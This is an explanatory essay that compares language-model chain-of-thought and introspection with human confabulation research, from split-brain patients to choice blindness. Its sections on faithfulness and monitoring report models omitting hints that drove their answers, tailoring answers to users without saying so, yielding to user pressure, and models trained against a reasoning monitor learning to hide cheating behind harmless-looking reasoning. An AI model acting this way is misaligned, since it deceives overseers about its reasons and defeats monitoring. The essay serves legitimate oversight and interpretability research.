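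Each half of the brain mainly processes what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In most people the left half produces speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* points out that his speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow, so he should have been unable to explain the shovel. But when they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said it was simple, and that the claw went with the chicken and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

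Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which *Creative brains* describes as a system that connects bits of incomplete information to make sense of the world, even when the connections are wrong. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, likens a model's chain of thought to the interpreter's explanations. If the comparison holds, a supervisor who reads a model's reasoning learns little about what caused its answer, just as the experimenters learned little about the cause of the patient's choice from his explanation about chicken sheds.

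### How divided the patients are

In the textbook account, a split-brain patient says he saw nothing on the left while his left hand picks out the right object, suggesting that two minds share one body. Pinto and colleagues challenged this in *Split brain* (2017). Their two patients could not compare objects across the two halves of the visual field, but they knew when something had appeared on either side and could report it in words or with either hand. The paper concluded that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that two separate systems could produce the same results by cueing each other, for instance through tiny movements of the eyes or face.

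Researchers from both camps then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that perception is largely divided while the control of responses is largely unified, and that the evidence cannot settle whether a patient has one conscious mind or two. They add that patients who reported seeing "nothing" may have meant that they could not identify what they saw. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of a single patient, automatic processing appeared divided while deliberate processing appeared unified.

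This dispute doesn't undermine the shovel story, because a patient could know that something appeared on the left without knowing that it was snow. But the two halves of the brain exchange more information than the textbooks suggest, and the research is based on a small number of patients who differ from one another.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

People with intact brains also misreport their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which researchers asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

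Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they chose something, people rely on common ideas about what would plausibly cause such a choice, such as the quality of a garment's knit. Their reports are accurate when those ideas happen to be right, and an onlooker with the same ideas would explain the choice just as accurately.

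Other psychologists thought this went too far. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts much more reliably while working on a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings study. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right, and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the last, will tend to end up with the rightmost pair. Yet the shopper judges by quality throughout, and position affects only the order of the comparisons. The shopper may therefore be right about how they chose, even though they are wrong that the last pair was better. People's reports can be badly wrong about a particular cause without being worthless in general.

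### What makes stated reasoning faithful

For language models, researchers ask whether the stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this down into four conditions:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the answer. If one can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
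- **Causal dependence.** The answer really depends on the stated steps and does not come from somewhere else.
- **Completeness.** The reasoning discloses every factor that was critical to the answer, though it need not describe every computation.
- **Soundness.** The steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Their example is a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. The prompt might also include the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that writes out the usual steps, copies 32 at the end and never mentions the line has violated dependence and completeness. Another model might miscalculate the third side as 16 and then use 13 in the sum without saying so. Its answer would be correct but wouldn't follow from the written steps.

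Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, yet they also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second position is more convincing, since a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include its mistakes.

### Results on older models

An early test of models resembles the stockings study. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often picked that position even when it was wrong. Their explanations never mentioned the order and gave other reasons for the wrong answer. According to Barez and colleagues, biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

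In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, such as a statement that the answer was C, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space was probably not the main reason for the omissions.

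Neither experiment looked inside the model, but Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did so with Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing which internal features contributed to which others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how such a trace can be checked. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a "Texas" feature before it answers "Austin". When Lindsey's team replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This changed answer comes from the model itself, although the trace comes from a substitute network trained to imitate it.

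Lindsey and colleagues found that the model adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path estimates the sum from approximate values, near 36 and near 60, while another computes the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory well, because the model gave the explanation people usually give for a sum, and someone who had never seen its activations would have guessed the same.

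### Rates for 2026 models

Young (2026) repeated the hint test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

These rates are much higher than Chen's, but the tests differ. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Chen's 39%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The higher rates therefore aren't evidence that newer models are more faithful.

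The scoring method also matters. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any telltale phrase, such as a mention of the professor, as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint that the prompt gave | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
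|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference is clearest with the professor's opinion. Models nearly always mentioned it, but in almost half the cases the judge did not classify their reasoning as relying on it. Similarly, a person who says "my boss agrees, but I chose this on the merits" may be leaving out that the boss's opinion caused the choice.

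Whether a model appears to acknowledge a hint also depends on where one looks. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint. Among cases where the model followed the hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. This resembles Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and explaining afterwards, though a final answer may omit the hint because it is short and written for the user.

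Hints in test questions are easy to notice. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models in a setting closer to everyday work. The models were asked about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and could see signs of the user's views. Each model got these signs in the user's message in some runs and in a tool call's result in others, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the user's views.

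All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the signs came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. A low rate is harmless if the model rarely follows the user's views, so Gema and colleagues also calculated the share of all answers that were tailored without any record of it:

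unrecorded tailoring = F × (1 − R)

F is the share of answers that follow the user's views, and R is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to do so. If F is 50% and R is 60%, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers follow the user's views with no record of that decision in the reasoning. This share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tools in every model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

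### Differences between the model and the patient

The patient explained his choice after he had made it, so his story about the chicken shed can't have caused the choice. A chain of thought usually comes before the answer, and the model generates the answer from text that includes that reasoning. The reasoning can therefore help cause the answer even if it leaves out other influences.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let x be a question, c the reasoning that a model writes without a hint, and c* the reasoning it writes with a hint but without mentioning it. If P is the probability of the hinted answer, then

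direct effect = P(x with hint, c) − P(x, c)

indirect effect = P(x, c*) − P(x, c)

The indirect effect is the hint's effect on a model that doesn't see the hint but continues from reasoning the hint influenced. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was clearly present in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, and it was sometimes larger than the direct effect. When the hint was an answer in the metadata, the direct effect was mostly larger, which is closer to inventing reasons for an answer already chosen.

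Zaman and Srivastava conclude that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness, because any explanation in words has to leave things out. As evidence, they report that across 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, though the chance stayed below 50% for the other two small models. But a mention in just 13% of attempts would produce that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a supervisor normally sees only one attempt. Reasoning that passes on a hint's influence without naming the hint meets the relevance condition but still fails on completeness, so the supervisor would read an argument for answer B without knowing that a professor's opinion had prompted it.

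The second difference is that no connection in the model has been cut. The patient's speaking hemisphere never received the snow scene, whereas the hint is part of the text from which the model generates its reasoning. Training also changes how often models mention the hint, which a missing connection would not explain. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 7%.

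Barez and colleagues call the split-brain comparison speculative and propose another cause for the mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its computation. A network computes along many paths at once, but a chain of thought can describe only one line of reasoning at a time. A model may both remember that √144 is 12 and be able to calculate it, so deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning leaves the answer unchanged. Training can also give a model an incentive to hide its real reasons, which the split-brain patient did not have. In an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, models that lost reward when a monitor flagged their reasoning learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating.

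Models therefore resemble split-brain patients in giving invented reasons, but the cause is different. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers are a better comparison, at least for the addition example, where the model gave the conventional explanation after the fact.

### False reasons and uninformative ones

The evidence shows that a model's stated reasons can be false, but not that they carry no information. In Chen's experiment, the reasoning revealed the hint in at least a quarter of the cases, and in Zaman and Srivastava's, it influenced the answer even without mentioning the hint. On hard problems, a model may need the written steps to reach an answer, which makes them difficult to leave out. Baker and colleagues also read models' reasoning and caught them cheating on programming tasks.

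How much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning depends on the monitor and on where the model got the user's views. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna score how far each answer was tailored to the user, then calculated how likely it was to score a tailored answer above an untailored one. Guessing would give 50%. Luna reached 71–73% with the reasoning and did about as well with only the conversation and the answer. The reasoning added 1 to 2 percentage points when the user's views were in the message and no detectable amount when they came from a tool. GPT-4o mini, a weaker monitor, gained 2 to 3 points in both situations.

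Asking for better explanations helped only some models. When Gema and colleagues asked for the source of every relevant piece of information, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven of the 15 models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models reported less of how they had tailored their answers to views in the user's message. Barez and colleagues instead recommend checking a model's reasoning against other evidence, much as investigators compare a witness's account with documents. Researchers can plant hints, alter reasoning steps or change activations to see whether the answer changes.

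Until someone has made such checks, a model's stated reasoning is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A supervisor who sees a plan to cheat in the chain of thought has good grounds to investigate. Reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if the model has just read the user's emails.

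## Whether models notice swapped answers and altered internal states

The shoppers who gave false reasons for choosing a pair of stockings knew which pair they had chosen, but people can also lose track of which option they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and sometimes asked why they chose it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

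Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to catch than swaps between similar ones, though participants caught somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose. The researchers named this failure choice blindness.

Participants explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some of their reasons applied only to the photograph they had been handed, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others applied only to the one they had chosen, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too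 polite to mention it.

Philosophers disagree about what the participants got wrong. On one view, they still preferred the first face and were mistaken about their own choice, so their reasons were confabulated. On the other, which Dominic Lopes defended in 2014, believing that they had chosen the second face made them prefer it, so their reasons described a real preference and they only failed to notice that it was new. Participants who later chose between the same two faces again tended to pick the one they had been handed, which supports this second view. A 2018 experiment with political opinions found that such changes could last a week and were larger when people had argued for the opinion wrongly attributed to them. But this doesn't settle whether the preference had already changed when people began to explain it or changed because they explained it.

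### Swapped preferences in training data

Preference training relies on people's choices between answers, so choice blindness could matter for alignment. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as the worker's selection, with a request to justify the choice.

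The workers failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One worker had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

Not all of these workers missed the swap, however. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly said that the answer was not the one they had selected. The justification matched the worker's original answer in 34.5% of cases and the one swapped in in 21%. Most of the rest were too vague to match either. Many workers may have remembered their reasons and paid little attention to the page.

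In another experiment, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of the training data for two reward models. Swapping 16% of the pairs halved the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% halved it in a model with 2 billion. Accuracy on the usual test barely changed, falling by 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model when 10% of the pairs were swapped. Swaps did much more harm when Wu concentrated them on pairs where the choice between the two answers was closest.

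When half the pairs are swapped at random, the labels contain no information about which answer is better. Wu used a reward model trained on such data to pick the best of 64 answers, and its picks were no better than random ones. The model still gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen an improvement.

The experiment with people suggests that workers hold many of these preferences loosely, which is a reason to ask more than one person about each pair. These results don't show that choice blindness corrupts real training data, because the swap came after the worker had clicked on an answer, and a labelling platform would have stored that click correctly.

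### Model judges

Developers often use language models as judges in place of people. Wu asked 15 models to choose between the answers in 200 pairs and explain why. The user then calmly told the model it had chosen the other answer, with words such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that answer stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the wrong attribution in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Even the worst model did far better than the human workers.

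Wu then repeated the test after the models had first answered with only a letter and no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also did significantly worse, one improved, and six still caught nearly every error. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by comparing the user's claim with their own written reasons. But the letter was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 could have checked the claim against it. It may have given the user's statement more weight than a single letter.

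Explicit pressure had a much larger effect. The user correctly named the model's choice, then said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models, after Wu excluded two because of a coding error. Most of these models could tell what they had chosen, so they were yielding to the user rather than showing choice blindness. Not every switch was a mistake, because many of the pairs were close, and the human workers agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time.

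The analogy with choice blindness therefore fails to predict the behaviour of most of the models and holds weakly for the rest. Wu also reports that models were easier to mislead when their preference was weak, as one would expect of people. However, Wu called a preference weak when it went against the human label, which doesn't measure how strongly the model favoured its answer. As a remedy, developers can keep a model judge's written reasons in the conversation, which helped four models a great deal but gave little protection against pressure.

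### Rereading and remembering

The comparison between people and models was unequal. A person handed the wrong photograph has to compare it with a memory. A model answering a second question gets the whole conversation as input, including both options and its own reply, so it can catch the swap by reading.

When a model processes later words, it also uses its activations for earlier ones. But in normal operation the same text produces the same activations, so they can't contain any information about a particular run that isn't already in the text.

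Suppose a model says it has secretly picked a playing card but doesn't write down which. If a hundred runs reach this point with identical text, the model is in the same state in all of them, so no run has its own card to remember. The model has to pick one when the user asks. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment with this structure. Once a model had named a choice, its explanations followed that choice, whichever it was. When the researchers wrote a secret choice into the models' context beforehand, the models recovered it in all 160 cases.

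Models can also misjudge where text in a conversation came from. For the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly replaced the word "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word while the model was still writing. Qwen2.5-72B found "rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week, apologised, and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" In another trial, Qwen2.5-14B mistook "doormat" for a typing error by the user.

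To test whether a model can report anything about itself that isn't in the text, researchers have to change its activations without changing the text.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models. His method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for 100 other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread.
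2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and answers it, add the vector to the activations in one layer: h′ = h + αv. Here h stands for the normal activations, v for the vector and α for the strength of the injection.
4. Count a success only if the model coherently reports an injected thought and identifies the right concept.

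The model also has to report the thought before or while mentioning the concept, because the added vector makes it more likely to write about bread. A model that had just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The released models almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The injection did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so a general bias towards yes does not explain the result. The result depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

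Even a successful report may be partly invented. In one trial, the model correctly linked the injected thought to shouting but also described it as "overly intense", which the experiment cannot confirm.

### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey's other main experiment comes closer to the card trick. He gave the model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, and asked which word came to mind. He then wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually called it an accident.

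Next, Lindsey added the vector for bread to the activations for the sentence before the inserted reply. Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the vector only after the inserted word did not have a similar effect.

The text was the same with and without the vector, so rereading it can't explain the difference. In the face experiment, this would be like swapping the photograph and also altering the participant's memory of which face they liked. Lindsey's explanation is that the model compares the word with its earlier activations, which represent what it was about to say. So the model's answer about its intention depends on something internal, though it confabulates the reason.

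A simpler possibility is that the vector changed how the model represented the sentence, so that bread seemed a natural association when the model considered the question afresh. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, so the vector had not overwritten the text, but it may still have changed what the sentence meant to the model.

### How a model detects an injection

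Other researchers have repeated concept injection on open models, whose activations anyone can examine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the process in Google's Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features in the later layers push the model to answer "No". Soon after the injection, many other features, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, together suppress these "No" features. When the researchers reset 200 of the "No" features to their normal values during an injection, the model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model uses largely separate parts of the network to name the concept.

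The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B still couldn't tell the difference after fine-tuning on example dialogues, but it could after preference training. But post-training may also suppress some of this ability by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

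Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often detected an injection without correctly identifying the concept. When Qwen reported a thought but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people correctly sense that something has happened and then guess what it was.

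A general tendency to say yes accounts for some of the reports of injected thoughts, but not all of them. With a strong injection at one layer, Qwen claimed in 29% of its coherent answers to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims.

A network can also contain a signal that doesn't show up in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the model could only use what remained in its stored activations. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when they had injected nothing. They then applied the network's final step, which turns activations into word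 probabilities, to the intermediate layers. A clear "yes" emerged around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60 and faded in the last two or three layers.

The model was more likely to report an injection when its prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. The probability of a "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and to only 0.8% without one. But the same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it doesn't help every model. A model's denial that anything has happened is weak evidence about its internal state, because a different prompt may produce a different answer.

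The Qwen model's activations also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. When the model had to choose from a list of nine concepts, it nearly always identified programming but never identified cats or bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had access to the content of the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a lingering vector can make a word more probable without the model recognising why.

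### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that none of this yet establishes introspection in a strong sense. They set two conditions:

- **Privileged access.** The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone.
- **Second-order computation.** The model must represent something about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". It isn't enough for those states to influence the report.

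The second condition is necessary because everything a model writes depends on its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues also describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become large enough. This rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything.

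One earlier type of test fails even the first condition. Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled short descriptions of moral and immoral acts according to a model's own activations, then asked the model to predict the labels of new examples. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the model. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the most common label.

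Concept injection meets the first condition because the text stays the same. But in Lindsey's trials, every altered state was also unusual, so a model that could only detect that something was odd would have scored as well as one that could detect that someone had changed its activations.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. The researchers then asked the models to say whether there had been no intervention, a manipulated prompt or an injection. Llama did little better than chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two manipulations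 apart. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models because their activations are not available outside Anthropic.

This is good evidence that the open models can't identify an injection as such. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found that Qwen detected an injection about as well when they falsely told it that they had retrained its weights as when they told it the truth. The evidence is weaker that the models can't notice when something is unusual. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, so a model that reports something unusual may be right that it is there but wrong about where it came from. The process in Gemma fits this reading, since many kinds of disturbance can switch off its default "No".

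### Reporting what one's choices depend on

Nisbett and Wilson asked whether people know what influenced an ordinary choice, whereas an injected vector is not a usual cause of a model's behaviour. A test of whether someone knows what influenced their choice has to rule out good guessing. In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed counting a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could infer with the same amount of computation or less.

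By that standard, some apparent successes fail. Felix Binder and colleagues had trained models to predict their own behaviour, and each model predicted itself better than a second model trained on its behaviour could. According to Lindsey's summary, Song's team replied that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and that a model is most like itself. They found no advantage beyond this similarity. Lederman and Mahowald cite another study by Song's group, in which some smaller models failed to introspect about their own knowledge of language.

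The best evidence that a model can report what its choices depend on comes from preferences that researchers invented. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of fictional characters, according to random weights that the training data never stated. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, extended the method to open models. Each character values an option by adding up its features:

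U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are features such as noise and price, each scaled from 0 to 1, and p₁ to p₅ are the character's weights. Suppose Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine, and his weights are −0.8 for noise, −0.3 for price and zero for the other three features. A quiet, expensive machine (noise 0.2, price 0.9) scores −0.43 and a loud, cheap one (noise 0.7, price 0.1) scores −0.59, so he chooses the quiet one. After training on many such choices, the model is asked in a new conversation how much each feature matters to Samsa.

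The model has no earlier choices to reread. Because the weights are random, an onlooker who reasoned like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, from what people usually want in a product such as a washing machine, would get them wrong. Plunkett's team found that the GPT models could still report the weights accurately, and that training could improve their accuracy.

In Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, this ability appeared only in large models and late in training. Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of the weights matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but didn't describe their weights accurately. The descriptions from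 the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even tended to contradict their choices.

Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether the choices and the descriptions had a common cause. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to each task. The two sets of estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in models that described themselves accurately, compared with 0.08 in models that did not. Accurate descriptions therefore seem to draw more on the stored preferences that produce the choices than inaccurate ones do.

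So the claim that models, like people, have no access to the causes of what they do is too strong. It fits the model that added numbers one way but described the method taught in school, and Opus 4.1's invented reasons for saying "bread", but not the models that correctly reported random weights. Nisbett and Wilson's critics made a similar objection to the claim about people.

Researchers still disagree about how models produce the accurate reports. Singh and colleagues note that a model may be using stored knowledge of its preferences without observing any of its decisions. Similarly, someone who knows that they always buy the cheapest brand can correctly explain a purchase without having observed themselves decide. Reports based on stored knowledge would be useful to a supervisor as long as that knowledge is accurate, but they would leave out an influence specific to one occasion, such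 as a hint in the prompt.

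## Persuasion, prior commitment and pressure to lie or cheat

People can change what they say or do after hearing an expert's opinion, writing an essay or seeing a colleague cheat, and a language model can be given any of these as text in its prompt. Psychologists have proposed a cause for each effect. People defer to experts because an expert's opinion is usually evidence that a claim is true. They adjust their attitudes to fit what they have freely done because a mismatch between the two is uncomfortable. They cheat more after a member of their own group cheats because the member's cheating shows them what the group accepts.

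### Expert opinion

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles on questions such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible. They attributed the articles to a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for some students and to a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper Pravda, for others. Articles attributed to trusted sources changed more opinions. In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman found that students paid more attention to the quality of the arguments for a proposed exam if they expected to take it themselves, and were influenced more by the source's expertise if they did not.

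*PARROT*, a test by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni that first appeared in 2025, measured how often 22 models adopt an expert's mistake. Each model answered 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once in neutral form and once with a supposed expert's confident claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. For medical questions, the supposed expert was a physician with years of clinical practice. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

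| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, with expert | Gave the expert's answer | Switched to the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 4% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 74% | 57% | 33% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 71% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 11% | 7% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 91% | 88% | 8% | 5% |
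| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 4% | 1% |

The two right-hand columns differ because a model sometimes gives the expert's wrong answer even to the neutral version of a question. GPT-5 gave the expert's answer on 47 questions, but on 35 of them it had given the same answer to the neutral version. OpenAI's newer models were far less susceptible than GPT-4, and Grok 4 Fast did much better when it could reason first.

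Susceptibility also depended on the subject. GPT-4 gave the expert's answer on 43% of elementary mathematics questions and 98% of questions about global facts. For GPT-5, the figures were 0% and 9%. Çelebi and colleagues attribute these differences to uncertainty, which also makes models more likely to change their answers when a user simply disagrees.

In a smaller comparison, post-training made two Qwen3.5 models less likely to give the expert's answer. The 2-billion-parameter version gave it 27 percentage points less often than its base model. This fits the finding that base models already defer to claims in the question.

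*PARROT* has no condition in which a layperson makes the same claim, so it cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of any confident assertion. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied the source and the evidence independently. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then presented a counter-claim that the model itself had written. The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (a = 1) to the World Health Organization (a = 4), and the evidence from a small pilot study (e = 1) to a large randomised trial (e = 4). They measured persuasion as

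trust elasticity = (shift towards the counter-claim) / (a × e)

When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source was enough to move the models further. The students likewise relied on the source when they had little reason to study the arguments. A sensible listener would also do this, since the source is the main thing left to judge by when a study is poor.

Qi and Lerman conclude that all four models were nearly immune to persuasion on clearly false claims, with average elasticities from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the division makes these numbers look small. A model that moved by one full point in all 16 combinations would average only

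(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)² / 16 ≈ 0.27

So Llama may have moved by about a point on claims where it should not have moved. Models' behaviour partly matches human deference to experts, though the effect is much weaker in the strongest models that *PARROT* covered. Weak evidence also influences models, as it does people. These results can be explained without assuming that models are awed by authority.

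### Writing an essay and coming to believe it

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs and actions conflict. A smoker who learns that smoking kills could stop, but may find it easier to doubt the evidence. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment two years later, participants did a dull task and then told the next person that it was enjoyable. Participants who were paid $1 to say this rated the task as more enjoyable afterwards than those who were paid $20. Festinger's explanation was that $1 was too little to justify the lie, so people resolved the conflict by changing their opinion of the task.

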